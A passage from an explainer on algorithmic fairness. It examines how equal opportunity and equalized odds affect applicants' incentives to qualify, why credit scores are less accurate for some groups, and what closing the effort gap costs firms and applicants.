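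The lender may also underestimate the value of a better score. In the original example, making B's test as accurate as A's would raise the firm's profit per 100 applicants from 3.2 to 17.6 if the share of B's applicants who invest stayed at 40%. Once applicants responded, that share would rise to 80% and the profit to 59.2. A single employer in Coate and Loury's labour market could count only on the smaller gain, because it cannot change a group's effort alone.

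### Shifted scores and noisy scores

Equal opportunity does correct some flaws in a score. In Komiyama and Shimao's first example, group B's scores run 10 points higher than A's, and equal opportunity corrects this shift if the firm may use a separate cutoff for each group. Any pair of cutoffs that equalizes the true positive rates, such as 0.5 for A and 10.5 for B, also equalizes the false positive rates, so both groups have the same incentive.

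Equal opportunity does not equalize incentives in the example where B's scores are ten times as noisy as A's. To accept 80% of qualified applicants in each group, the firm must also accept 44% of A's unqualified applicants and 77% of B's. If acceptance is worth $10,000, the incentive to become qualified is about $3,600 for A and $300 for B. Choosing a different true positive rate does not close the gap, because B's ROC curve lies below A's except where the firm accepts everyone or nobody.

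*How Do Fair Decisions Fare in Long-term Qualification?* (Zhang, Tu and colleagues, 2020) finds a gap in a different kind of model. Each person's probability of becoming or remaining qualified depends on their group, whether they are qualified now and whether the institution has just accepted them. Applicants do not weigh costs against rewards. The institution decides again in every period, and the paper studies cases with only one equilibrium.

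Zhang and colleagues first consider groups that would become equally qualified without a fairness rule. Imposing equal opportunity preserves this equality if the groups have the same score distributions, but destroys it if the distributions differ. The rule can therefore create a gap as well as fail to close one, although Zhang and colleagues note that groups rarely become equal without intervention.

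In another of Zhang and colleagues' cases, as in the pass/fail example, qualified people have the same scores in both groups but unqualified people do not. Equal true positive rates then require one cutoff for everybody, which gives the groups different false positive rates. Zhang and colleagues assume that acceptance helps people become or stay qualified, and that the institution gains enough from accepting qualified people relative to what it loses by accepting unqualified ones. Under these assumptions, they prove that equal opportunity narrows the gap but never lifts the disadvantaged group above the other.

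In Zhang and colleagues' model, the disadvantaged group is the one with the lower false positive rate, the opposite of the pass/fail example. An unqualified person who gets a loan or a job may learn from it and qualify later, so false positives help a group. In the investment game, false positives remove a reason to qualify. Equal opportunity lets false positive rates differ between groups, which can leave a gap in either model. Which group falls behind depends on whether undeserved acceptance acts more as training or as a disincentive.

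Zhang and colleagues also simulated their model with the American credit scores from Hardt and colleagues' study, comparing black and white borrowers. The results depended heavily on whether good borrowers stayed creditworthy after a rejection. If they usually did, equal opportunity could close the gap between the groups. If they seldom did, the rule worsened the inequality as accepted bad borrowers became more likely to turn into good ones. The scores come from real people, but the researchers chose the probabilities that borrowers' creditworthiness would change.

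### Why scores are less accurate for some groups

In the same credit data, Hardt and colleagues found that the score predicted default more accurately for white people than for minority groups. Komiyama and Shimao found a similar difference in an American survey of young people. They trained a classifier to use school records, attitudes, behaviour and location to predict whether a person had a grade average of at least 3.0. The classifier was more accurate for the 2,028 white people in the data than for the 782 black people.

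Komiyama and Shimao suggest that training may have fitted the classifier to the majority. Training normally minimises the total error across the whole sample, which is 72% white. It would therefore favour a change to the model that corrects 2% of the predictions for white people and makes 4% of those for black people wrong, because that change corrects about 41 predictions and makes about 31 wrong.

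If this were the main cause, training a separate model for each group or giving the smaller group more weight would largely solve the problem. Blattner and Nelson (2021), in *How Costly is Noise?*, tested both remedies on American mortgage applicants, using credit records from a database of 50 million people. They measured accuracy by the area under the ROC curve (AUC), which is the chance that a randomly chosen person who repays has a better score than a randomly chosen person who defaults. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. Since nobody can observe whether a rejected applicant would have repaid the mortgage, they looked at whether applicants defaulted on other debts, such as credit cards and car loans, in the following two years.

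The AUC of VantageScore 3.0, a widely used commercial score, was 7% lower for minority applicants than for others, and 9% lower for the poorest quarter of applicants than for the rest. The two tests in the pass/fail example have AUCs of 0.8 and 0.7, a difference of 12.5%, so the example exaggerates the difference in this market. An AUC summarises every possible cutoff, so it does not show how much false positive rates differ at the cutoff a lender uses.

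Blattner and Nelson then built their own models from the credit records of about 365,000 applicants, 23% of whom belonged to a minority. Their models reproduced the difference in accuracy. Fitting separate models or giving the smaller group extra weight did not noticeably reduce the difference, with either a simple statistical model or more flexible machine learning. The models for different groups relied on similar variables in similar ways, so using a joint model introduced little error. This is strong evidence against majority fitting as the main cause in mortgage lending, but it does not rule out majority fitting in Komiyama and Shimao's survey, which is far smaller.

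Differences in the credit records themselves accounted for more of the accuracy gap, roughly half by what Blattner and Nelson call a back-of-the-envelope calculation. The commercial score had an AUC of 0.72 for people with one or two accounts on file and 0.85 for people with 10 to 14, and minority applicants were about twice as likely to have only one or two. The score was also less accurate for people with a serious past default (0.72) than for those with a clean record (0.82), and minority applicants were about twice as likely to have such a default.

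The rest of the gap was concentrated among people with clean records, for whom the score has to predict a first default. Adding records of payday loans, which ordinary credit files omit, did not narrow the gap, so poorer and minority borrowers' use of payday lenders probably does not explain it. Blattner and Nelson think it more likely that these borrowers have less stable incomes, which makes their defaults harder to predict from any past record. If so, collecting more credit history would not close the whole gap.

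More recent work on lending mostly concerns a different error, in which a model misestimates the risk of default for particular groups. Coots, Bartlett and colleagues (2025), in *Algorithmic Bias in Lending*, audited about 80,000 loans from an American online lending platform. The platform withheld its own risk score, so the researchers trained a model on the same data without race or gender. Their model underestimated the risk of default for black borrowers and overestimated it for women. Adding race and gender corrected these errors but raised the model's overall AUC only from 0.665 to 0.667.

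This resembles the shifted scores more than the noisy ones, and separate cutoffs for each group could in principle compensate for a pure shift. However, Coots and colleagues note that American fair lending law bars lenders from using race or gender in their decisions. Their audit also cannot show that a shift alone explains the errors. Blattner and Nelson found in simulations that noise alone produces similar errors when groups differ in underlying risk, and Coots and colleagues do not report the AUC for each group.

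*Unequal Uncertainty* (2025) likewise notes that thin and incomplete credit histories are a likely source of less certain predictions. It adds that lenders may send applicants with uncertain predictions to further review, which would burden some groups more than others.

In hiring and admissions, the information in an application can mean different things for different groups. Liu and colleagues cite recommendation letters that describe competent men and women differently, and extracurricular activities that only wealthier students can afford. A model may then recognise qualified people more easily in one group, even if it has plenty of data on both.

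Thin credit records can also persist because people who cannot get credit do not build the history that would make their next application easier to judge. Blattner and Nelson call this cycle credit score hysteresis. They estimate that making scores equally precise for all groups would cut the disparity in mortgage approvals by up to half. That estimate holds each group's default risk fixed, whereas in the investment game a more precise score would also give more people a reason to become creditworthy.

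## Why does equalized odds on a derived predictor close the gap?

Under equal opportunity, the chance of acceptance for people who do not invest can still differ between groups. Equalized odds makes that chance equal too. If the groups also have the same costs and stakes, their members have the same incentive to invest, so the same share of each group invests. Komiyama and Shimao prove this in two lines. A firm may be unable to comply using the raw score alone, because if the score is less accurate for one group, there may be no useful pair of error rates that both groups can share. The derived predictor, which Hardt and colleagues introduced, gives the firm such a pair.

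### Cutoffs with no useful point in common

On an ROC graph, a firm that rejects everybody is at (0, 0), and one that accepts everybody is at (1, 1). Lotteries lie on the diagonal between these points because they accept qualified and unqualified applicants at the same rate. The height of a point above the diagonal is TPR − FPR, which is the incentive to invest when acceptance is worth 1. Equalized odds requires both groups to be at the same point.

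In the pass/fail example, accepting exactly those who pass puts A at (0.2, 0.8) and B at (0.4, 0.8). The only other cutoffs accept everybody or nobody, so (0, 0) and (1, 1) are the only points the groups share. A firm that had to satisfy equalized odds with cutoffs alone would have to choose one of these. Neither gives applicants any incentive to become qualified, which costs at least 0.2 in this example, so the effort gap would close because nobody in either group would invest.

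Scores with many values can have the same problem, for example when B's scores are ten times as noisy as A's. Some pairs of ROC curves cross between their endpoints, but Hardt and colleagues point out that the crossing point may be a poor compromise between false positives and false negatives.

If a score is simply shifted upward in one group, separate cutoffs are enough for equalized odds. The two ROC curves coincide, although the same point corresponds to a different cutoff in each group. Hardt and colleagues call such curves matching. Separate cutoffs are always enough for equal opportunity if the curves are continuous, because the firm can find a cutoff for each group that gives the required true positive rate.

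### Mixing decisions at random

A firm can build a derived predictor without retraining its classifier. It needs past data on scores, groups and true qualifications to work out the acceptance probabilities, but then needs only an applicant's score and group to make each decision.

With a pass/fail test, the firm chooses two probabilities for each group: *a*, the chance of accepting someone who passes, and *b*, the chance of accepting someone who fails. In group A, this gives

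TPR = 0.8*a* + 0.2*b* and FPR = 0.2*a* + 0.8*b*.

In group B, the true positive rate has the same formula, but FPR = 0.4*a* + 0.6*b*.

Hardt and colleagues show that these choices reach exactly the points in a four-sided region. Its corners are the four procedures that involve no chance: reject everybody, accept those who pass, accept everybody, and accept only those who fail. Points below the diagonal are worse than a lottery, and excluding them leaves a triangle for each group. Both triangles have corners at (0, 0) and (1, 1), and the third corner is (0.2, 0.8) for A and (0.4, 0.8) for B.

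B's triangle lies entirely inside A's. At a false positive rate of 0.4, for example, the firm can reach a true positive rate of up to 0.85 in group A and 0.8 in group B. It can therefore make its decisions about A as inaccurate as its decisions about B, but it cannot make its decisions about B as accurate as its best decisions about A.

The firm then looks for the most profitable point that both groups can reach. Hardt and colleagues write this as a linear program with four unknowns, the values of *a* and *b* in each group. Their version minimises the expected cost of mistakes, which is equivalent to maximising the firm's profit as long as the qualification rates stay fixed. When both groups are at the same point, the firm's profit per applicant is

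π × x_q × TPR − (1 − π) × x_u × FPR,

where π is now the share of all applicants who are qualified. Profit changes in a straight line as the firm moves across the triangle, so at least one corner is always among the best choices.

Suppose that 40% of each group is qualified. The firm gains 1 from each qualified person it accepts and loses 1.2 on each unqualified one. Per 100 applicants, rejecting everybody earns nothing and accepting everybody loses 32. The point (0.4, 0.8) earns 32 − 28.8 = 3.2, so the firm chooses it. In group B, it accepts everyone who passes and nobody who fails. In group A, it needs

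0.8*a* + 0.2*b* = 0.8 and 0.2*a* + 0.8*b* = 0.4,

which gives *a* = 14/15 and *b* = 4/15. With 375 applicants from each group, all the numbers come out whole:

| | A, qualified | A, unqualified | B, qualified | B, unqualified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pass | 120 | 45 | 120 | 90 |
| Fail | 30 | 180 | 30 | 135 |
| Accepted after passing | 112 | 42 | 120 | 90 |
| Accepted after failing | 8 | 48 | 0 | 0 |
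| Accepted in all | 120 | 90 | 120 | 90 |

In each group, the firm accepts 120 of 150 qualified applicants and 90 of 225 unqualified ones, so the acceptance rates are 0.8 and 0.4. The incentive to invest is 0.4. With costs spread evenly between 0.2 and 0.7, the share of each group that invests is (0.4 − 0.2)/0.5 = 40%, as the firm assumed. The firm accepts 210 of 375 applicants, or 56%, from each group.

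Without the rule, effort was 80% in A and 40% in B, and the firm accepted 68% of A and 56% of B. Equalized odds therefore closes both gaps by lowering A to B's level. This makes the firm and members of A worse off and leaves B's position unchanged.

The random draws also give different outcomes to people who look identical to the firm. The firm rejects 11 members of A who passed, 8 of whom are qualified. It accepts 56 members of A who failed, but no one in B who failed.

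Random decisions can also make treatment more even. *Individual Fairness In Strategic Classification* (2026) studies applicants who can spend resources to adapt to a classifier, and proves that any fixed cutoff violates individual fairness, the principle that similar people should receive similar treatment. A randomised cutoff can satisfy the principle if its distribution meets certain conditions. Solving a linear program again gives the best such distribution, even with an added constraint for fairness between groups. In the pass/fail example, however, the random draws treat people differently across groups, because someone who fails has a 4/15 chance of acceptance in A and none in B.

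### Scores with many values

When a score has many values, the reachable region for each group lies between the diagonal and the ROC curve, with any dents in the curve bridged by straight lines. Hardt and colleagues show that the firm can reach any point in this region with at most two cutoffs per group. The firm accepts everyone above the upper cutoff, rejects everyone below the lower one and decides at random between them.

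In the noisy-score example, with B's cutoff midway between the average scores of qualified and unqualified people, the firm accepts 52% of B's qualified applicants and 48% of the unqualified ones. To produce the same rates in A, it could accept those who score more than about 2.2 points above the midpoint, reject those who score more than 2.2 points below it and toss a coin for everyone else, about 95% of the group. With stakes of $10,000, A's incentive to invest would fall from about $3,800 to B's $400.

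At each false positive rate, the highest true positive rate that both groups can reach is the lower of the two on their ROC curves. The group with the less accurate score therefore limits what the firm can achieve in both groups. Hardt and colleagues see this as a reason for firms to build good predictors for every group. In the pass/fail example, making B's test as accurate as A's would raise the firm's profit from both groups under equalized odds, but only from B without the rule.

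Hardt and colleagues prove that adjusting a finished score can work as well as training a fair classifier from the start. If the raw score is the best possible estimate of each applicant's chance of being qualified, given all the features and the group, then the best derived predictor is as good as any procedure that satisfies equalized odds using the same information.

If the score is only close to that ideal, the added loss is small. Suppose no mistake has a loss greater than 1, and the shares of qualified and unqualified people in each group who score above any cutoff are within one percentage point of their values under the ideal score. The average loss per decision is then at most about 0.03 above the minimum. Both results take the applicants' qualifications as given, so the procedure that is best for today's applicants may not be best once people respond to it.

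### Theorem 3 and its proof

Komiyama and Shimao define an equalized-odds policy in two steps. The firm derives a new score that has the same error rates in both groups, and then applies a single cutoff to it. Their Theorem 3 is that both groups have the same qualification rate in every equilibrium under this policy. The proof applies the investment condition:

1. At the firm's cutoff, TPR(A) = TPR(B) and FPR(A) = FPR(B).
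2. The incentive to invest, ω × (TPR − FPR), is therefore the same in both groups.
3. Since π = G(ω × (TPR − FPR)) and both groups have the same distribution of costs G, π(A) = π(B).

A group's acceptance rate depends only on π and the two error rates. These are the same for both groups, so their acceptance rates are equal. This rules out an asymmetric equilibrium, no matter how much the groups' raw scores differ.

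The proof uses only the applicants' side of the game, so it does not depend on what the firm believes, how much it gains from a good applicant or whether it maximises profit. The groups therefore make equal effort as soon as applicants respond to the equal error rates, even if the firm's beliefs are still wrong. The proof also holds for any other procedure with equal error rates. The derived predictor matters because it lets the firm equalize them without accepting everybody or nobody.

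Komiyama and Shimao also simulated hiring using their survey of young Americans. At the best equilibrium under each policy, the effort gap between white and black applicants was 9.8 percentage points without a fairness rule, 8.8 with a single cutoff, 12.8 under demographic parity and zero under equalized odds. Komiyama and Shimao took the scores from real people but calculated the applicants' effort from the investment condition. The zero gap therefore illustrates the theorem but is not evidence that people would behave this way.

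One of the theorem's three assumptions about the groups is that they have the same distribution of costs. Komiyama and Shimao initially allow each group its own distribution, but then assume that costs are uniformly distributed over the same range in both. Any other shared distribution would give the same result. But if becoming qualified costs one group more, equal incentives no longer produce equal effort.

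They also use a single value of ω for everybody. If acceptance is worth less to members of one group, perhaps because they earn less in the same job, the same error rates give them a weaker incentive.

The remaining assumption is that an applicant's score depends only on group, qualification and chance. A qualified member of A is then equally likely to pass whether 40% or 80% of A is qualified, so the error rates do not change with effort. The assumption may not hold if the people who stop investing differ from those who would never have invested.

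For example, suppose those who stop investing in group A do better on the test than A's other unqualified members, which raises the share of A's unqualified applicants who pass from 20% to 30%. If the firm keeps using the probabilities 14/15 and 4/15, A's false positive rate rises to 0.47. A's incentive falls to 0.33 and its effort to 27%, while B's effort stays at 40%. The firm would have to measure the error rates again and choose new probabilities.

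The error rates must also be equal when measured against true qualifications. If past records wrongly mark some of B's qualified people as unqualified, a firm can equalize the recorded error rates while the true rates differ. Applicants respond to their true chances, so a gap can remain even though the firm's records show none.

The result is also limited because the game assumes that anyone who invests in qualification becomes qualified. Hardt and colleagues describe two situations in which this may matter. In one, an insurer's score combines a person's driving record with group membership. In the other, a lender's score is the person's wealth, which directly affects whether they can repay. They show that the scores, groups and outcomes can have the same joint distribution in both cases, so equalized odds calls for the same correction. But if wealth determines who can repay and applicants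 cannot change their wealth by investing in qualification, equal incentives will not close a gap in repayment.

### Equal effort at a low level

Theorem 3 guarantees that the groups make equal effort but doesn't determine how much. In the pass/fail example, a firm that believes fewer than 37.5% of all applicants are qualified expects to lose money at (0.4, 0.8), so it rejects everybody. Nobody then invests, and the firm's belief comes true. This equilibrium satisfies equalized odds, as does the one with 40% effort in both groups.

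Equalized odds can also spread this kind of collapse from one group to the other. Without the rule, the market has an equilibrium in which 80% of A but nobody in B is qualified. Suppose the firm then has to satisfy equalized odds. If the groups are equally large, 40% of all applicants are qualified, which is just enough for the firm to choose (0.4, 0.8), and effort settles at 40% in both groups. But if B makes up 60% of applicants, only 32% are qualified, so the firm rejects everybody and A's effort falls from 80% to zero. Equal opportunity would have the same effect here, because the firm would lose more on B than it earns from A.

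The two rules can also lead to very different levels of effort. Suppose the groups are equally large and the firm loses 1.4 on each unqualified person instead of 1.2. With 40% of B qualified, the firm loses 1.6 per 100 applicants by accepting everyone in B who passes (32 − 24 × 1.4 = −1.6). Under equal opportunity, the firm can bear this loss because it earns 58.4 per 100 from A, so effort can stay at 80% in A and 40% in B.

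Under equalized odds, the firm's decisions about A must be as inaccurate as its decisions about B, so it would lose 1.6 per 100 applicants in both groups. At any other pair of error rates the groups could share, too few people would invest for the firm to make a profit. In the only equilibrium, the firm rejects everybody and nobody in either group invests. This closes the 40-point effort gap that equal opportunity leaves in this example.

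With the original loss of 1.2, a firm could avoid the collapse by committing to its rule before applicants invest, as the court does in Jung and colleagues' model.

### Equal incentives without equal error rates

If effort were the only concern, the firm would need to equalize only the difference TPR − FPR. On the ROC graph, the groups could then be anywhere on the same line parallel to the diagonal. With the same qualification rate and the same incentive in each group,

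acceptance gap = FPR(A) − FPR(B).

In the original pass/fail example, with a loss of 1.2, the firm could accept two thirds of the members of A who pass and none of those who fail. A's true positive rate is then 0.53 and its false positive rate 0.13. The incentive is 0.4, the same as in B, so 40% of each group invests. But the firm accepts only 29% of A, compared with 56% of B:

| Firm's rule for group A | A's TPR | A's FPR | A's effort | B's effort | A accepted | B accepted |
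|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accept all who pass | 0.80 | 0.20 | 80% | 40% | 68% | 56% |
| Accept 2/3 of those who pass | 0.53 | 0.13 | 40% | 40% | 29% | 56% |
| Accept 14/15 of those who pass and 4/15 of those who fail | 0.80 | 0.40 | 40% | 40% | 56% | 56% |

A firm that only had to equalize incentives would choose the rule in the middle row over the one in the last row, because it would earn about 11.7 per 100 members of A instead of 3.2 once effort has settled at 40%. Both rules give A the same incentive, but the middle rule does so by rejecting qualified people, while the last rule accepts more people, both qualified and unqualified. Qualified members of A therefore have a 53% chance of acceptance under the middle rule, compared with 80% for qualified members of B.

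Equal effort can also arise without any fairness rule, even when the error rates are far apart. Suppose group A's test is strict and group B's is lenient. In A, 50% of qualified people and 10% of unqualified people pass. In B, 90% and 50% pass. If the firm accepts everyone who passes, the incentive to qualify is 0.4 in both groups. With costs spread evenly from 0 to 1, 40% of each group invests. If the firm loses 0.6 on each unqualified person it accepts, its best choice in both groups is to accept only those who pass, so it accepts 26% of A and 66% of B.

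This equilibrium violates equal opportunity, since the true positive rates are 0.5 in A and 0.9 in B. To satisfy equalized odds, the firm would accept everyone in A who passes and 2/7 of those who fail, but only 5/7 of those in B who pass. Both groups would then have a true positive rate of about 0.64 and a false positive rate of about 0.36. The 40-point acceptance gap would disappear, and the firm would accept about 44% of each group. But the incentive would fall from 0.4 to 2/7, and effort from 40% to about 29% in both groups.

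Equal error rates are therefore sufficient but not necessary for equal effort in this model. Equalized odds makes the firm's decisions less accurate for only one group when that group's test is better in every respect, as in the original example. Both groups can lose part of their incentive to invest when each group's test is better in a different respect.

### A general test of fair algorithms

Shimao and colleagues turn the concern with effort into a general test called strategic best-response fairness. The test considers groups that are identical before anyone acts and have identical conditional payoffs. An algorithm learns from data that may be biased, and people choose their best response to it. The algorithm passes if the groups behave identically in equilibrium.

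An earlier conference version, *Strategic Best Response Fairness in Fair Machine Learning* (2022), applies a game-theoretic model to different types of fair algorithms and finds that many fail. According to the paper, such algorithms may make predictions fair while creating a new difference in behaviour between privileged and unprivileged people.

Algorithms that ignore group membership can fail, as the examples of a single cutoff showed. Burke notes in *Overcoming Bias in AI Technologies* that they may still penalise attributes correlated with race or gender. Algorithms that enforce demographic parity can fail for a different reason. Burke reports an argument by Warut Khern-am-nuai, one of the researchers behind the framework, that if an algorithm accepts women and men at the same rate by setting different thresholds, women will notice that it favours them and have less reason to obtain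 further qualifications. Coate and Loury's patronizing equilibrium has the same mechanism, but parity can also lead to equal effort, so this failure is a risk rather than a certainty.

Whether equal opportunity passes depends on what "identical groups" means. If the groups have the same costs, stakes and score distributions, Zhu's result shows that the rule removes the gap in that model. If they have the same costs and stakes but the algorithm judges one group less accurately, a gap can remain, as the pass/fail example shows. The second case is more relevant to an algorithm trained on biased data, which can make scores less accurate for one group.

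Algorithms that use equalized odds can pass in both cases, by the argument behind Theorem 3. *Addressing Fairness in Machine Learning Predictions* calls them the exception among fair algorithms, but says they can't be used in many practical settings. A derived predictor needs each applicant's group at decision time, so American lenders could not use one to equalize error rates by race or gender. It also needs records of applicants' true qualifications, which lenders lack for the people they reject.

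The paper proposes an algorithm that does not have to use group membership explicitly. According to Burke, the researchers' approach suppresses the relationships between group membership and the other variables. Khern-am-nuai gives the example of lower school grades in poor areas, where many students are black, even though the same students could do well at university. This adjustment could correct scores that are too low for one group. It is less clear whether it could help when scores are noisier for one group, because removing the influence of group membership does not add the missing information about who is qualified.

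## What does closing the gap cost?

Equalized odds closes the gap by making the firm's decisions about one group as inaccurate as its decisions about the other. The firm loses money on the extra mistakes, and loses more when applicants respond by investing less. Komiyama and Shimao estimated the cost for an imaginary employer, using U.S. Bureau of Labor Statistics survey data on young Americans.

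### A simulated employer

The employer cannot see school grades, so it uses a classifier to predict which applicants have an average of at least 3.0. Komiyama and Shimao trained the classifier on two thirds of the 2,028 white and 782 black respondents and tested the policies on the rest. The test group would include only about 260 black respondents.

Komiyama and Shimao based the rewards on incomes in 2015, when the respondents were in their early thirties. Average income was $53,097 for people with a grade average of at least 3.0, $40,604 for people with lower grades, and $46,640 overall. They assumed that income reflects productivity and that the employer pays everyone the overall average, so the employer gains $6,457 from a qualified hire and loses $6,036 on an unqualified one. They also set the applicants' stakes at $6,036, to represent the difference between the average wage and what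 a person could earn with minimal effort. Applicants' costs are spread evenly from zero to the largest incentive that any cutoff could give either group.

The table gives the results in dollars per applicant. Social welfare is the firm's profit plus the applicants' payoffs, so the applicants' share is the published social welfare minus the published profit.

| Policy | Effort gap | Firm's profit | Applicants' payoff | Social welfare |
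|---|---|---|---|---|
| No fairness rule | 9.8% | 1,614.3 | 724.3 | 2,338.6 |
| Single cutoff | 8.8% | 1,596.9 | 707.8 | 2,304.7 |
| Demographic parity | 12.8% | 1,564.8 | 846.4 | 2,411.2 |
| Equalized odds | 0% | 1,004.3 | 407.9 | 1,412.2 |

Equalized odds removes the effort gap but reduces social welfare by 40%. Komiyama and Shimao attribute the loss to less accurate decisions about white applicants.

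Demographic parity raises social welfare by 3%, even though it widens the effort gap. Without a rule, the cutoff for white applicants is so lenient that a stricter one would encourage more of them to invest. Parity leads the firm to raise that cutoff and lower the one for black applicants. Komiyama and Shimao explain that extra effort by a large majority can outweigh the loss from hiring less qualified members of a small minority. But in their figures the firm earns slightly less, and the whole welfare increase goes to applicants. A stricter cutoff cannot make white applicants better off, so black applicants must receive the gain through easier acceptance.

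Komiyama and Shimao did not simulate equal opportunity, so these figures don't show the cost of that weaker rule. They also did not report acceptance rates, although their theorem implies that equalized odds leaves no acceptance gap. The table covers only the best equilibrium under each policy, so it omits any benefit from moving a group out of a worse one. The simulation also assumes that good grades result from a decision to invest and that they account for the whole income difference.

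Komiyama and Shimao's formula for applicants' welfare adds the cost of effort, which it should subtract. This is probably a misprint, since the printed formula would give far larger totals than they report.

### Gains and losses in the pass/fail example

In the pass/fail example, suppose the groups are equally large and the firm loses 1.2 on each unqualified person it accepts. When it accepts exactly those who pass, it earns 0.592 per member of A and 0.032 per member of B, or 0.312 per applicant on average. Under equalized odds it earns 0.032 per member of each group, so its profit falls by 90%.

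Most of that loss comes from the applicants' response. If 80% of A and 40% of B still invested, the firm would accept only four more unqualified people per 100 members of A, and its average profit would be 0.288. Profit instead falls to 0.032 because half of the people in A who used to invest stop investing. If we assumed that behaviour stayed fixed, we would estimate the cost at 8% of profit.

Hardt and colleagues estimated this cost with their credit data. Their lender makes money only on people with at least an 82% chance of not defaulting. It earned 99.3% of the maximum profit with a single cutoff, 92.8% under equal opportunity, 80.2% under equalized odds and 69.8% under demographic parity. If borrowers responded to the rule, the costs could be quite different.

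Group A's acceptance rate falls from 68% to 56% under equalized odds, which looks like a loss for its members. Yet measured by expected payoff after the cost of investing, none of them is worse off. Qualified members still have an 80% chance of acceptance, so those with costs below 0.4 invest as before and receive the same payoff. The others do better than before by not investing, because their chance of acceptance without qualifying has doubled to 40%. The average payoff in A was

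0.8 × (0.8 − 0.4) + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.36,

where 0.4 is the average cost among those who invested. It becomes

0.4 × (0.8 − 0.3) + 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.44.

Applicants thus gain a little while the firm loses a lot, but in the simulated employer's case both lose. This is probably because a firm whose score takes many values can respond to lower accuracy by raising its cutoffs, which also excludes qualified people. Hardt and colleagues found this in their credit data, where equalized odds made it slightly harder for people who would not default to get loans, in every group.

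The cost also depends on where the market starts. In the table below, the total is the firm's profit plus the average payoff of all applicants:

| Outcome | Firm's profit | A's payoff | B's payoff | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No rule, firm rejects all of B | 0.296 | 0.36 | 0 | 0.476 |
| Firm accepts exactly those who pass | 0.312 | 0.36 | 0.44 | 0.712 |
| Equalized odds | 0.032 | 0.44 | 0.44 | 0.472 |
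| Group B gets the better test | 0.592 | 0.36 | 0.36 | 0.952 |

If the firm was rejecting everyone in group B, equalized odds barely changes the total and transfers most of the firm's profit to applicants. Equal opportunity would do better from the same starting point because it leads to the outcome in the second row.

Giving B the better test produces the highest total, before counting the cost of developing that test. In both groups, 80% of members then make the effort to qualify and 68% are accepted, without any fairness rule. But the average payoff in B falls from 0.44 to 0.36, because more members spend effort on qualifying and fewer are accepted without qualifying. The firm keeps the whole gain unless competition forces it to share some with applicants, or qualifications have value elsewhere.

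*Algorithmic Fairness in Business Analytics* (2022) argues more generally that fairness often seems costly because firms keep using the same flawed data. If a lender's model is inaccurate for people without traditional credit histories, for instance, the lender can look for other data about them.

*Resource-constrained Fairness* (2024) reports experiments in which fairness cost more when the model was less accurate for the disadvantaged group, and less when that group was small, since fewer decisions had to change. Group size has the opposite effect in the pass/fail example under equalized odds. If B makes up 10% of applicants, equalized odds reduces the firm's profit from 0.536 to 0.032, a larger drop than with equal groups, because it worsens decisions about the other 90%.

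### Does a fairness rule encourage better scores?

Hardt and colleagues expect firms to improve their scores in response to both equal opportunity and equalized odds. They expect equalized odds to provide the stronger incentive, because the cost of an inaccurate score for one group does not shrink in proportion to the group's size.

In the pass/fail example, with group B at 10% of applicants, giving B the better test raises the firm's profit per applicant by 0.056 if there is no rule and by 0.56 under equalized odds. The gain is larger under equalized odds because the firm can then use its accurate test fully in group A as well.

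In two other models, a fairness rule also gives the decision-maker more reason to improve its information. In *Social Bias Meets Data Bias* (2022), errors in one group's data do not affect decisions about the other group unless a fairness rule links them. Without that link, the firm has little reason to correct a small group's data. *Fairness in Ranking under Uncertainty* (2021) describes a portal that can identify the best majority candidate but not the one minority candidate who is slightly better. Under the paper's fairness rule, the portal loses more from this uncertainty, so identifying that person becomes much more valuable to it.

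Fu, Aseri and colleagues (2019), in *'Un'Fair Machine Learning Algorithms*, reach the opposite conclusion. In their model, a firm makes a single investment that makes its score more accurate for both groups, but more so for the regular group than for the protected one. Applicants do not respond to the selection rule, and accepting everyone in either group would lose money. Fu and colleagues prove that the firm invests less and earns less under equal opportunity than with a single cutoff.

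To see why, suppose half of each group is qualified, and the firm gains 1 from each qualified person it accepts and loses 1.5 on each unqualified one. Scores run from 0 to 1. In the regular group, an investment of *s* spreads unqualified people evenly between 0 and 1 − *s* and qualified people evenly between *s* and 1. In the protected group, it separates them half as much. For every pair of applicants, one from each group, the investment costs 0.58 × *s*/(1 − *s*). Solving the model with these numbers gives:

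| Rule | Investment, *s* | Regular TPR | Protected TPR | Protected FPR | Profit per pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single cutoff | 0.33 | 50% | 40% | 20% | 0.010 |
| Equal opportunity, same investment | 0.33 | 50% | 50% | 30% | −0.015 |
| Equal opportunity, best investment | 0.12 | 13% | 13% | 7% | 0.003 |

The firm accepts no unqualified members of the regular group in any of these cases. If its investment stayed the same, equal opportunity would raise the chance of acceptance for qualified members of the protected group from 40% to 50%. But the firm would lose money, because it would also have to accept more unqualified members of that group. It therefore cuts its investment by about two thirds and raises both cutoffs. Qualified people in both groups end up with a 13% chance of acceptance.

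Whether the protected group loses depends on how risky it is to accept its members. Fu and colleagues show that the group's true positive rate falls when the expected loss from unqualified members is high enough relative to the expected gain from qualified ones. When the risk is smaller, the lower cutoff can outweigh the lost accuracy.

The disagreement depends largely on which improvements in accuracy a firm can pay for. Hardt and colleagues consider improvements for the group with the less accurate score, such as collecting missing credit records. Fu and colleagues consider general improvements, such as a better algorithm trained on the same records, which mostly help the group whose score is already more accurate. A fairness rule can encourage a firm to invest in the first kind of improvement and discourage it from investing in the second.

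Equalized odds can discourage general improvements even more than equal opportunity does. Fu and colleagues extend their result to any rule that lowers the protected group's cutoff relative to the other group's, but the extension does not cover a derived predictor that also makes random choices. With the numbers above, a small investment returns about 0.625 for every 0.58 spent under either rule in the table. Under equalized odds, the firm cannot use the extra accuracy in the regular group, so the same investment returns only 0.50. The firm therefore invests nothing and accepts nobody.

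Fu and colleagues also consider a case in which equal opportunity raises the protected group's qualification rate to the regular group's. The firm still invests less than with a single cutoff, partly because sorting applicants is less valuable when fewer are unqualified. They assume the rise in qualification rather than deriving it from applicants' incentives. In the investment game, a less accurate score would discourage people from qualifying.

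Data from Prosper, an online lending platform, support the theoretical model's assumption that accuracy differs between groups. On 3,776 applications, the best predictive model was correct about repayment for 73% of men and 65% of women. This result doesn't show how firms change their spending in response to a fairness rule.

### Levelling down

A policy levels down if it achieves equality by making better-off people worse off without helping anyone else. *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning* (Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell, 2023) argues that many fairness methods level down and that developers can rarely justify this.

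A cancer-screening system might miss more future cases among black patients than among white patients. Developers can flag more black patients as high risk, which catches more cancers but also leads to more unnecessary checks. If a gap remains when further flagging would reduce accuracy too much, the developers can still close it by relabelling some white patients as low risk. More white patients then go without follow-up care, without any benefit to black patients.

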